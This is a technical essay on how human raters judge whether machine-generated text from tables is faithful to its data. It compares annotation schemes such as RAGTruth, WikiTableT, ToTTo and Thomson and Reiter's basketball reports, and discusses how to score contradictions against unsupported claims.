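An empty field can mean that the value is unknown, that there is none, or that the question does not apply. The field itself does not show which, so a rater has to infer it from other information. If "Died" is empty, someone born in 1990 is probably alive, but for someone born in 1850, the table is missing the date.

In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators checked descriptions of restaurants and bars that language models had written from Yelp business records and customer reviews. Some fields in the records, such as those for outdoor seating, Wi-Fi and reservations, held "null", the standard marker for a missing value. Some models treated null as "no" and wrote, for example, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when that field was null. The annotators marked these statements as hallucinations because a real negative in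 the same data usually appears as "False" or "No". They classed the statements as baseless information rather than conflicts, which is consistent with reading null as unknown, and tagged them separately so that other researchers could exclude them.

That tag greatly changes how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare on the restaurant texts. Annotators marked 354 spans in the texts by the 2023 version of GPT-4 and 384 in those by GPT-3.5, but 59 per cent of GPT-4's spans came from null values, against 18 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The two models look almost equally unreliable when these errors are included, but without them GPT-4 has 145 marked spans and GPT-3.5 has 315.

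A partial table can contradict a superlative but can't establish one, and the same goes for claims with words such as "only" and "all". *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) gives the example of a basketball report that has Marc Gasol "leading the Grizzlies" with 18 points, although his teammate Mike Conley scored 24. Conley's score refutes the claim even if half the team is missing from the table. But a rater would need every player's score to support a claim that Conley led the team.

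Raters need a complete table to support a count, and often to refute one. One refuted statement in TabFact gives the total number of candidates in an election and the number from each party. The example table shows only California's districts 3, 5, 8, 14 and 15, so other districts are missing. A worker can reach a verdict by counting the rows only if they assume the statement covers just the rows shown.

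A swapped name often contradicts the table. In another of Thomson and Reiter's examples, Lou Williams scored 14 points and had one rebound, Solomon Hill scored 30 and had six, and the text gives Hill's figures to Williams. The table rules the sentence out because a player has only one points total per game, but it is unclear where the error lies. A rater can correct both numbers or just the name, and the annotators had to choose whichever correction counted as the fewest mistakes. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" has no single shortest correction, because changing either the player or the team makes it true.

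Other swaps use only words from the table but produce a statement that is unsupported, not contradicted. "Ana Ruiz starred in The Long Field" moves the director into the cast, but directors sometimes act in their own films, and the table has no cast list. A sentence can also contradict the table because of the sentences around it. In one report, "added 15 points" describes Isaiah Thomas after a sentence about the Grizzlies' scoring, which implies that he played for the Grizzlies when he was on the other team.

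Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, sorted 30 texts from each of several small models into four groups: faithful, entity substitution (swapped names), topic drift (including leaked parts of the prompt), and other unsupported content. For LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words over several passes rather than writing from left to right, further training on the task raised substitutions to 40 per cent of the sample. But the same trained model scored only 0.068 for contradiction on an automatic inference check. The two measurements are not directly comparable because they used different prompts, one with a single worked example and one with three, but they suggest that a check for contradictions alone would miss many swapped names.

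### Wrong by the data or wrong in the world

These difficulties all arise because raters judge the text against a table. Thomson and Reiter's annotators instead judged computer-written basketball reports against the facts. One report stated that the Phoenix Suns' next game would be away to the Boston Celtics, although the system had no data on the next game. A rater checking the sentence against the data would treat it as invented even if it were true. The annotators marked the location and the opponent as errors because the Suns played at home against the Sacramento Kings, but they would have marked neither if the system had guessed correctly.

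Thomson and Reiter chose to check statements against the real world rather than the system's input data. They believed this was closer to what users want, since someone reading a match report cares whether it is true, not which database it came from. They also expected it to be easier for annotators who know basketball, because they can use websites they already trust and do not have to check whether a fact they know to be true is also in the input. Finally, systems may have different inputs. One might use data from earlier games as well as the current one, so comparing systems against their data would require a separate display for each.

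Raters who can look up the facts also no longer have to decide whether the table is complete, because most unsupported statements can then be shown to be true or false. The paper does not stress this advantage. Annotators labeled the remaining statements "not checkable". These were claims that nobody could verify, such as what the players were worried about, and claims that would take too long to verify.

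The two standards also treat likely inferences differently. If the data record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but no location, the game was almost certainly in Memphis, though the league does play some games abroad. Thomson and Reiter observe that "in Memphis" would always be an error under the data standard, but would be an error under their own standard only if the game was played elsewhere. Their version of the data standard is strict, and raters who were allowed to use ordinary background knowledge might accept "in Memphis" as supported.

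One argument for judging text against the data rather than real-world facts is that a system that invents fixtures will get most of them wrong, and if raters accept the correct ones, the rating partly measures luck. Raters also often cannot check the facts. They can look up a basketball result, but not a patient's blood pressure or a company's internal sales figures. If the table has a mistake, judging against real-world facts penalises the system for reporting the table accurately. Niu and colleagues, who also chose the data, add that language models often get detailed facts wrong when they rely on memory, partly because what they learned may be out of date. Their annotators therefore marked additions that might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, but tagged them as possibly true so that users with a looser standard could exclude them.

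The data standard had a visible effect in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had workers compare pairs of sentences drawn from human-written reference texts and the output of 16 systems, which wrote from the fact tables of Wikipedia biographies. Workers considered how natural each sentence sounded, whether it captured the most important information, and whether it kept to the table. Adding information that wasn't in the table counted against a sentence even if the information was true.

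Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons, using eight pairs for each of 1,100 tables. About 500 workers took part, but only one judged each pair, so a single choice may be unreliable even though the totals are fairly stable. The researchers converted the choices into scores with Thurstone's method, which scores a system higher when workers preferred its sentences more often.

| Source of the sentences (2019) | Score |
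| --- | --- |
| Pointer-generator network | 0.40 |
| Human-written reference texts | 0.20 |
| Basic neural system with attention | −0.12 |
| Fixed template | −0.19 |
| Basic neural system | −0.28 |

The references ranked second, behind the pointer-generator network, a neural system that can copy words from its input. The margins of error were about 0.03, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Dhingra and colleagues attribute it to information in the references that the tables lack. In a separate task, three workers judged whether each reference contained only what a reader could infer from its table, and the majority said yes for just 38 per cent. Agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.30, and workers sometimes differed over what a reader could reasonably infer.

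One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table lists drumming and his birth in Seattle, but no band. The sentence is correct, so Thomson and Reiter's annotators would have no reason to mark it, but Dhingra and colleagues' workers had to count it against the human writer. That rule partly explains the references' low score. The score also reflects style and choice of content, because workers made one overall choice instead of rating faithfulness separately.

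The data standard seems right for testing a system, and the world standard for deciding whether a particular text is fit to publish. A developer has good reason to find out where a true sentence about Silkworm came from, even though an editor has no reason to delete it.

### Evident and subtle errors

Niu and colleagues distinguished conflicts, which contradict the source, from baseless information, which goes beyond it, and divided each into evident and subtle types. An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, is easy to verify without much context. A subtle conflict changes the meaning in a way that takes more careful reading to notice. Evident baseless information consists of made-up details, while the subtle type adds inferred details, opinions or assumptions about what is normal.

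| Type | Source | Generated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | The record has "false" for reservations | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A review says the place is always crowded, so tables are hard to find | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The record has "true" for takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A review praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

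Annotators highlighted each faulty span and assigned it one of the four types. The first two examples are clear enough. The "crowded area" example is a subtle conflict, since nearly all the words come from the review, but the review describes the restaurant as crowded and the generated text describes the neighbourhood that way.

The last two examples are harder to tell apart. Delivery is a plausible inference from takeout, since many restaurants that offer one offer the other. The happy hour times are exact figures with no basis in the source, and a customer might turn up at five because of them. From the written definitions, one might expect delivery to be labeled subtle and the happy hour times evident, but the labels are reversed. The paper also describes the evident types as more severe. However, how easily a rater notices an error is separate from how much harm it does, and a subtle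 error may do more harm because it is less likely to be caught.

### Whether a contradiction is worse than an invention

It is natural to consider a contradiction worse than an invention. If the table is right, a contradicted statement is certainly false, whereas an invented one may be true. A contradiction also replaces correct information. A reader told that The Long Field came out in 2016 doesn't get the correct year, whereas an added claim about a prize at Cannes doesn't displace anything else in the text. The system also had the correct information in its input and failed to use it. Santillana counts both kinds of error against a text's faithfulness score but also reports the rate of contradictions separately, as "hard hallucination".

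The opposing argument is that inventions are harder to deal with once the text is written. Anyone with the table can find and correct a contradiction, but an invention can only be deleted or researched, and a reader who trusts the system has no way to notice it. An invention may also be unlikely to be true. Nearly all the additions that Maynez and colleagues found in summaries by systems from 2020 and earlier were wrong, though current models may do better.

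How serious an error is often matters more than whether it contradicts the table. Suppose a patient's record gives a temperature of 38.1 degrees and has no entry for allergies. A summary that gives 38.2 degrees contradicts the record but will harm nobody. A summary that invents a penicillin allergy doesn't contradict the record, but it may lead a doctor to withhold the best treatment. A rule that always ranked contradictions lowest would wrongly place the first summary below the second.

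Merimi and colleagues treat topic drift, where a model writes about something other than the table, as a severe failure, and a swapped entity as a local one. This makes one kind of invention worse than one kind of contradiction. But readers will probably notice that a text is off topic, and may well believe a fluent sentence with one wrong name. The paper concludes that evaluations should record both the type and the severity of an error.

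Many rating schemes do not record contradictions and unsettled statements separately. In *SCOPE*, two descriptions tie if each has any fault, so a text with one invented prize would tie with a text that had the director, year and country all wrong. *Syntax Controlled Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation with Order and Semantic Consistency* (2022) has a measure called "Cont" that counts every fact in the text that is either missing from the data or in conflict with them, although its name suggests contradictions alone. A reader therefore cannot recover the number of contradictions from it.

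Treating the two alike is reasonable if the only decision is whether to accept a text as it stands, but separate judgements are more informative for most other purposes. The 2020 WebNLG competition came close to separating them. According to *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), people gave separate ratings from 0 to 100 for relevance (whether the text was based on the input) and correctness (whether it explained the input correctly). The Cannes prize should mainly lower the relevance rating, and the wrong year should mainly lower the correctness rating. In the 2023 edition, people instead judged omissions, additions, repetitions and fluency, according to *XQDT* (2026). None of these categories is specifically for contradictions, so a wrong year would presumably have to count as an addition, an omission of the right year, or both.

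## A five-point scale that puts contradiction, missing support and full support on one line

For WikiTableT, a dataset of Wikipedia sections and their data, Chen and colleagues asked raters how well a table supported each text. Raters chose from five answers, each with a written description, and used this single grade for both contradictions and missing support.

| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
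| 1 | The text completely contradicts the table |
| 2 | Some facts in the text contradict the table |
| 3 | The table does not support the text, and the text does not contradict the table |
| 4 | The table supports some of the text, and the rest does not contradict the table |
| 5 | The table completely supports the text |

Anyone can use these descriptions to work out which grade a text should get, whereas a scale from "poor" to "excellent" would leave that to each rater's judgment.

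### The study and its averages

The raters were 38 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who all held the site's "master" qualification. They produced 480 annotations, each covering the grammar, coherence and faithfulness of one text. Chen and colleagues timed a pilot study and set the pay at 30 cents per annotation, aiming for about $11 an hour. That rate allows about 98 seconds to read a text, check it against a table and answer three questions.

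All the texts were under 100 tokens. They came from articles about people, films, songs, albums and television series, and for people the study left out introductions and biography sections. A quarter of the annotations were for the human-written reference texts. The rest were for texts from three systems, which used the same trained model but chose words differently. The first used beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and outputs the most probable one. The second used nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most likely ones. The third used beam search but could not repeat any sequence of three tokens.

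| Source of the texts | Mean grade for faithfulness | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference texts | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Beam search | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Beam search without repetition | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Each source had 120 ratings, so the standard error of a difference between two of these means is about 0.1. The gap between the reference texts and the systems is no larger than that and could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the human texts from the generated ones. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the grades support, because nobody asked the raters to tell the texts apart, and two sets of texts can have the same average for different reasons.

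Each text also got only one rating. This let the study cover more texts for the same money, but nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed, and there is no second rating to correct a careless one.

The systems did differ on an automatic measure that compares a text's wording with both the tables and the reference text. On the test set, its precision was 65.8 for beam search and 54.2 for nucleus sampling. Restricting the texts to short ones on familiar topics did not change the trends in the automatic scores, so the choice of texts probably does not explain why the human grades were similar. The raters may have missed errors, and they also worked from a smaller table than the model had.

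### Records the raters did not see

WikiTableT has two main kinds of data. The article data are general facts about the subject, taken from the Wikipedia fact box and from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. They are the same for every section of an article. The section data, about a quarter of the records, are names, dates and link targets that software extracted from the section. The model received both kinds, along with the titles, but the raters who graded faithfulness saw only the article data.

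The missing quarter was important to the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version without the section data, its overall score on the same automatic measure fell from 35.8 to 20.8. Without the article data, it fell only to 31.7. The raters were therefore checking texts against the article data, which contributed less to the score.

One example in the paper comes from the "Controversies" section of the Wikipedia article on LeSean McCoy, an American football player. The article data include his date of birth, birthplace and occupation. The reference text is about a 20-cent tip he left at a burger restaurant and a tweet that gave away the plot of a Marvel film. Nucleus sampling produced the claim that he had played a leading role in "Erab of the Press", a Marvel film that does not exist. A rater who has only the article data can neither confirm nor rule out the tip. The same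 is true of the film role, since football players sometimes act, so the true statement and the invention both count as missing support.

This makes grades 3 and 4 hard to interpret. A text that keeps to the data the model received can still get a 4, or a 3 if it draws only on the section data. Some contradictions will also get these grades. If a text gives the wrong date for the quarrel over the tip, it contradicts the section data, but the rater can see only that the date is missing from the article data. Both effects push grades towards the middle of the scale.

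The reference texts probably lost the most points, because a human writer covers what the section needs, which may not be in the table, while a system can fill out its text with details that are, such as a birthplace and an occupation. This might be why the reference texts did not score higher than the systems' texts, though the published averages are not detailed enough to show it.

### A wrong year below an invented text

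Suppose now that the rater has the whole table, as with the four texts about The Long Field.

| Text | Supported statements | Unsupported | Contradicted | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 (director, country, running time) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Text 2 (director, Cannes prize) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Text 3 (Cannes prize, critics' praise) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Text 4 (director, country, running time, wrong year) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

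Text 4 gets the lowest grade, although three of its four statements are right. Text 3 contains nothing that the table supports and still finishes above it. If s, u and c are the numbers of supported, unsupported and contradicted statements, the grades amount to this rule:

- c = 0 and u = 0: grade 5
- c = 0, u > 0 and s > 0: grade 4
- c = 0 and s = 0: grade 3
- c > 0, and s or u is also above 0: grade 2
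- c > 0, s = 0 and u = 0: grade 1

A rater who follows the rule looks for contradictions before anything else, and a single one limits the text to a 2 at best. No amount of correct information can make up for it. (The wording leaves some room at the bottom, and a rater might well give a 1 to a text with nine wrong facts and one right one.)

When the grades are used to improve a system, this rule can favor inventing facts over risking errors. Replacing the wrong year in Text 4 with the invented Cannes prize would raise its grade from 2 to 4, because a claim that the table cannot refute lowers the grade less than one that it contradicts. Suppose a system adds a release year to Text 1 and gets it wrong with probability p. Its average grade will be 5 − 3p. If it adds the invented prize instead, the grade is always 4, which is higher whenever p is above one third. The best choice is to add nothing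 and keep the 5, since the scale gives no credit for covering more of the table.

Raters may not have been as strict as the rule. *Averaging Bias* gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence, like Text 4, and argues that people often accept such a summary because most of it is right. To test this, the study had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with the yes-or-no label that people had given each whole summary. On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than the strict rule that one error makes a summary unfaithful, and this was true with all five models. On the other two, it was true with three of the five.

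The differences were not large. For the most accurate judge, the correlation on one benchmark was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the strict rule. But an annotator also checked 78 sentences from summaries that people had labelled faithful, all of which the five models had unanimously rejected, and confirmed 61 as errors. WikiTableT's raters may have done better, because they were told to look for contradictions in the description of grade 2. If they did judge by overall impression, many texts like Text 4 would have received a 4.

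The raters missed some errors. One generated text in the WikiTableT study says that a marquess married a woman in January 1934 and gives her date of birth as September 1935. Another puts a basketball player's senior year before his junior year. Both got 5 out of 5 for coherence, even though raters were told to consider whether the text contradicted itself. A rater who overlooks two incompatible dates in one sentence could easily overlook a date that conflicts with the table.

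### Reasons for putting contradiction last

The previous section compared one contradiction with one invention, but the WikiTableT rule treats one contradiction as worse than any number of inventions. The best justification I can think of is that the grade estimates whether the whole text is true.

If the table is right, Text 4 as a whole is false because one of its statements is false, while every statement in Text 3 could be true.

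*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) defines a scale of the same shape for single claims, in terms of truth. A score of −1 means that the claim must be false given the evidence, and 1 means that it must be fully true. At 0 the claim is "equally likely to be true or false". A score between −1 and 0 is for a claim that must be false although parts of it are probably true, which describes Text 4 fairly well.

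This reading explains why grade 2 is below grade 3, but not why grade 3 is below grade 4. If each unsupported statement has an even chance of being true, a text that consists of one such statement has a 50 per cent chance of being wholly true and gets a 3. A text with one supported statement and ten unsupported ones gets a 4, although its chance of being wholly true is about one in a thousand. The chance that an unsupported statement is true is often below 50 per cent. Few films win a prize at Cannes, for example, so a system that invents such a prize will nearly always be wrong.

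Another justification is that the source may be incomplete. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators check answers against a short reference answer. They mark an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference, but not just because it makes a claim the reference lacks, since a short answer is not expected to contain everything that is true. WikiTableT's raters similarly could not see a quarter of the records, so missing support was weak evidence of an error, while a contradiction of the article data was still strong evidence.

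However, the annotators in the 2026 study also look up specific claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts, and they mark the false ones as hallucinations. An invented prize would therefore get the same label as a wrong year. Their protocol supports leniency only towards additions that have been checked and found to be true. Ji and colleagues say such additions can make a text more informative.

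*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* ranks contradicting sentences below fabricated ones "according to the severity of unfaithfulness". Its fabricated class excludes sentences that outside knowledge supports, leaving only additions for which the annotators found no support anywhere. It also ranks one sentence at a time. Text 4 would have two supported sentences and one contradicting sentence, and the ranking does not imply that the contradicting sentence outweighs the other two.

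Other five-point scales would reverse the order of Texts 3 and 4. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) gives a language model a scale on which contradictions and unsupported claims share the lowest grades, and the grade depends mainly on how much of the text has problems. Text 3 would get a 1, because a reader can verify none of it. Text 4 would probably get a 3, the grade for an answer that is mostly grounded but has minor hallucinations, or a 2 if the year counts as an important detail. This order seems more useful than WikiTableT's for someone who wants to know how much of a text to trust.

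### Amounts that the grade leaves out

A text gets a 4 whether it has nine supported statements and one invention or one supported statement and nine inventions. It gets a 2 whether it has one wrong year or is mostly wrong. Any contradiction leads to a 2, so that grade doesn't show whether the text also contains inventions, such as a Cannes prize that isn't in the table. The grade also doesn't depend on how serious an error is, so a release date that is one day off is graded the same as a wrong director.

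An experiment with a different scale shows how much information this loses. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-service conversations and replaced more and more of the sentences with faulty versions. In one series, each faulty version changed a fact, such as a price. In the other, it kept the original sentence and added a fact that was not in the conversation. GPT-4 then graded the summaries from 1 to 5, considering both the amount of unverifiable content and its effect on the reader. The table compares GPT-4's average grades with those that the WikiTableT wording would give.

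| Faulty sentences out of five | Changed facts: GPT-4 | Changed facts: WikiTableT wording | Added facts: GPT-4 | Added facts: WikiTableT wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.90 | 5 | 4.90 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 2 | 4.13 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2 | 3.15 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 2 | 1.29 | 4 |

Under the WikiTableT wording, the grade drops at the first fault and then stays the same, because each faulty sentence still contains some correct information. GPT-4's grades kept falling as faults accumulated. One changed fact lowered the grade about as much as two added ones, so GPT-4 also graded contradictions more harshly, but a summary full of additions scored almost as low as one full of contradictions. Jing and colleagues had deliberately made the middle grade lenient towards harmless additions. Their results come from a 2023 model and artificial errors, so the exact ratio has little general meaning.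 Counting facts or marking spans would directly record how much of a text is contradicted or unsupported.

### The companion question about the reference text

Chen and colleagues used nearly the same scale to ask whether the facts in the reference text supported the generated text. For this question, 28 workers gave 360 ratings, 120 for each system. They saw the generated text, the reference text and the titles of the article and section, but no data table. Grade 1 required only "quite a few" contradictory facts, whereas for the question about the table it required complete contradiction.

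The answers can differ from those about the table, so the ratings do not measure faithfulness to the data. For The Long Field, the table supports what Text 2 says about the director but neither supports nor contradicts the claim about a prize at Cannes. If the reference text mentioned the prize but not the director, these judgments would be reversed.

The mean grades were 3.6 for beam search and 3.8 for each of the other two methods. For this question, the paper also gives the number of ratings at each grade, with the systems combined, and the average perplexity of the corresponding reference texts. Perplexity measures how hard the texts were for the model to predict from the data. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Chen and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how open-ended an input is, or how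 much freedom it leaves the writer. The raters also graded relevance, which is how close in topic the generated text was to the reference text.

| Grade | Support: ratings | Support: perplexity | Relevance: ratings | Relevance: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 17.0 | 10 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 47 | 11.0 | 48 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 68 | 17.5 | 65 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 135 | 12.5 | 124 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 97 | 9.4 | 113 | 8.9 |

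Raters found a contradiction in 60 of the 360 texts (17 per cent) and full support in 27 per cent. Chen and colleagues link grade 3 to open-ended inputs, such as film plots, where a system can write a plausible story that shares no facts with the human one. They describe grade 3 here as meaning that "the shown tables" neither supported nor contradicted any fact, which must be a slip, since the raters were comparing two texts. Chen (2022), in *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, repeats the phrase and the numbers, so the thesis is not a second study.

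The link is plausible, but grade 1 has almost the same perplexity as grade 3. Grade 1 has only 13 ratings, so a few unusual texts could have strongly affected its figure. Perplexity falls steadily from grade 1 to grade 5 for relevance, but for support it falls, rises and falls again. The texts at grade 2 for support came from more predictable inputs than those at grades 3 and 4.

A likely reason is that a text can contradict another only if both are about the same facts. When the data leave little freedom, the system and the human writer will both mention the release date, and the system may get it wrong. When the data leave a lot of freedom, the two texts cover different facts, so there is nothing to contradict. If so, a text graded 2 is often closer to a fully supported text than one graded 3. The averages have no margins of error, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect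 if the scale measures both whether a text keeps to the subject matter of its source and whether it gets that subject matter right.

### Three systems with the same average

Researchers usually report such grades as a mean, which creates another problem. For example, three systems might each write three texts about The Long Field.

| System | Texts | Grades | Mean | Statements the table supports | Contradictions |
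| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Text 3 three times | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| B | Text 1 once, Text 4 twice | 5, 2, 2 | 3 | 9 of 11 | 2 |
| C | Text 2, Text 3 and Text 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 of 8 | 1 |

System A invents everything, while system B is mostly right but often gets the year wrong. An editor with the table at hand could fix B's texts in a few seconds but would have to discard A's. Both systems have a mean score of 3, which makes them look like typical grade 3 systems, even though none of B's texts deserved a 3.

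The published WikiTableT figures leave the same uncertainty. Beam search had a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.0 over 120 ratings. Those figures would fit 66 texts at grade 3 and 54 at grade 5, with no contradictions. They would also fit 24 texts at grade 2, 60 at grade 4 and 36 at grade 5, which would mean that one text in five contradicted the table.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses tools from economics to examine averages of this kind. Averaging assumes that raters perceive the steps between grades as equal, and the paper points out that researchers cannot verify this. It cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. On the WikiTableT scale, equal steps would mean that going from some contradiction to no support at all is worth as much as going from partial to full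 support, which is hard to justify.

They also prove that averaging can put two systems in the wrong order even if the steps between grades are equal. Suppose a rater has a precise opinion of each text between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole grade. System X always writes texts worth 3.0, so its mean grade is 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 3.1 and half are worth 2.1, so its true average is 2.6. The rater gives these texts 4 and 3, so Y's mean grade is 3.5. This reversal can happen only if the true averages are less than one grade apart, which is common when researchers compare a new system with a slightly older one. The proof applies less directly to WikiTableT, whose raters matched texts to descriptions rather than rounding a precise opinion.

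Raters also differ in how strictly they score. One may give mostly 2s and 3s to texts that another would give 4s and 5s. The WikiTableT workers gave between 12 and 13 annotations each on average. With one rating per text, a strict worker lowers the mean score of whichever system's texts they happen to rate.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the usual method on stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Based on earlier research, they expected five results, for instance that readers would prefer each model to the next smaller one. Ninety crowd workers graded the stories from 1 to 5, and the averages confirmed only two of the five. The human writer's average was significantly below the largest model's, where the researchers had expected no difference. When the same workers instead estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another,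 all five results appeared. This is only indirect evidence about grades for support, because the workers judged the quality of stories and the researchers assumed that their expectations were right.

For the usual method, the paper recommends a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, with examples of the best and worst possible output. A finer scale would let a rater distinguish a text with one invented claim from a text with nine. But the rater would still have to decide how many invented claims are as bad as one contradiction, and raters would presumably disagree.

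Statisticians have debated averaging ordered grades for nearly a century. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues that such averages have no meaningful interpretation and recommends ordinal regression, which estimates how likely each grade is without assigning distances between grades. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) acknowledges that averaging a 2 and a 4 into a 3 hides two opposite opinions, but suggests that both the average and the separate grades are probably useful in practice.

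An evaluation can also use only the order of the grades. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* scores automatic detectors by taking pairs of sentences with different labels and counting how often a detector ranks the worse sentence higher, with half a point for a tie. For a scale like WikiTableT's, the simplest remedy is to publish the number of ratings at each grade. Readers could then add up the 1s and 2s to see how often a system contradicted its table. Currently, they can add up these grades only for the question about the reference text.

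## Rating texts that are only partly supported

A rater who gives one grade to a whole text has to weigh its supported parts against its unsupported ones. Other protocols reduce that weighing by having raters judge smaller pieces. Text 4, about the invented film The Long Field, contains three supported statements and a wrong release year. A rater who judges whole texts as faithful or unfaithful marks it unfaithful. A rater who judges sentences passes two of its three, and a rater who judges facts passes three of its four. A rater who marks unsupported spans highlights only "2016", one of the text's 21 words.

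Sentences are convenient because punctuation shows where they end, but the result depends on how the writer divided the content. Suppose Text 4 began "Ana Ruiz directed this Spanish film, which came out in 2016" and gave the running time in a second sentence. It would make the same four statements, but only one of its two sentences would pass. Facts and spans avoid this problem, but raters have to decide where each begins and ends.

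### One fault fails the text

In the *ToTTo* evaluation, raters judged 500 random sentences from each of two systems from 2020. They marked a sentence unfaithful if it contained any information that neither the table nor a reference text supported. They recorded coverage separately, as the share of the selected table cells that the sentence expressed, so an unfaithful sentence could still get full credit for coverage. They also noted whether the sentence was more or less informative than each reference text.

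The all-or-nothing rule is easy to explain, and a rater can stop at the first fault. It suits ToTTo, whose reference sentences average 17 tokens, better than it suits long reports. If each statement in a text independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that a text with n statements is faithful is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77 per cent for five statements and 36 per cent for twenty. The basketball reports that Thomson and Reiter studied in 2020 averaged about 20 errors each, so nearly all of them would presumably fail, and the rule could not distinguish a bad system from a much worse one.

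The ToTTo dataset gives an idea of how much supported content the all-or-nothing rule can ignore. To build it, researchers matched Wikipedia sentences with tables, and annotators then deleted every phrase that the relevant cells did not support. One sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had been chosen for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The table did not include the title, so the annotator removed it but kept the mention of the championships. Deletions changed 85 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Most of the original sentences would have failed under the rule, although about 60 per cent of their words survived.

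Raters for *SCOPE* applied a similar rule to pairs of texts. If both texts had a fault, the raters had to declare a tie, however different the faults were. Otherwise, they could choose the more faithful text or declare a tie. Five volunteers each compared 25 pairs of descriptions of ToTTo tables, with the two descriptions in each pair shown in random order as Text A and Text B. Both came from versions of Llama 2, a 2023 language model. One version had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to avoid unfaithful text.

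A single word could determine how a pair of descriptions was judged. One table gave only a candidate's name (Ranil Wickremesinghe), his party and his share of the vote (48.43 per cent). The model with ordinary training wrote that he "won the presidential election" with that share, while the other model wrote that he "received" it. The first description is unfaithful because the table does not show who won.

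The model with extra training won 50 of the 125 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 56. A tie could mean that both descriptions were faithful or that neither was, so the share of faithful descriptions could be anywhere from 40 to 85 per cent for this model, and from 15 to 60 per cent for the other. But the difference between the two shares must be about 25 percentage points, because a description wins only if it is faithful and the other is not, and a tie affects both shares equally.

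This calculation assumes that the volunteers followed the rule. The instruction that a description should not "distort, omit, or add information" may have confused them, because their definition of faithfulness concerned only whether the table supported what the text contained. A volunteer who took "omit" seriously could fail Text 1 for leaving out the release year, which would tie it with the other three film texts.

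### Counting entities

In *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, 20 trained raters worked from entities, such as names, places and dates. They saw a table of facts about a person and a generated biography, listed the entities in the biography and calculated three figures:

precision = entities in the text that also appear in the table / all entities in the text

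recall = entities in the table that also appear in the text / all entities in the table

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Counting entities turns partial support into a percentage. If the running time counts as an entity, Text 4 has four (Ana Ruiz, Spain, the running time and 2016). Three of them are in the table, so the text's precision is 75 per cent. It covers three of the table's five rows, so its recall is 60 per cent. Together these give an F1 of 67 per cent.

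Precision measures support, recall measures coverage, and F1 combines them. The sentence "Ana Ruiz directed the film" has perfect precision but covers only one row out of five, so its F1 is 33 per cent. That is half the score of Text 4, which gives the wrong year. The paper includes coverage in the score on purpose, but it also reports precision separately, which is the more useful figure for readers who only want to know whether a text is supported.

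Even precision can miss errors, because an entity may appear in the table in a different role. One generated biography says that the physicist William Ayrton "died in London". His table lists London as his birthplace and gives no place of death. A rater who checks only whether "London" appears in the table will count it as a match. The paper also describes the comparison as being between the source table and a second table reconstructed from the text. Comparing the two row by row would reveal the error, but the instructions to raters do not include this step.

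Some claims contain no obvious entity. "Critics praised its photography", for example, has no name, date or number, so a rater might find nothing to count.

### Counting supported and contradicted facts

Counting facts keeps each value attached to the person or thing it describes. Researchers have used this method on computer-written basketball reports since 2017. Thomson and Reiter explain that raters saw individual sentences rather than complete reports, and counted the facts that the game data supported and those it contradicted. The 2017 evaluation used 20 sentences from each of 20 games.

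A 2021 evaluation also covered baseball. Raters did not need to know either sport, because they had examples of supported and contradicted facts and a sheet explaining the statistics. Three raters judged each report by counting the facts in four of its sentences.

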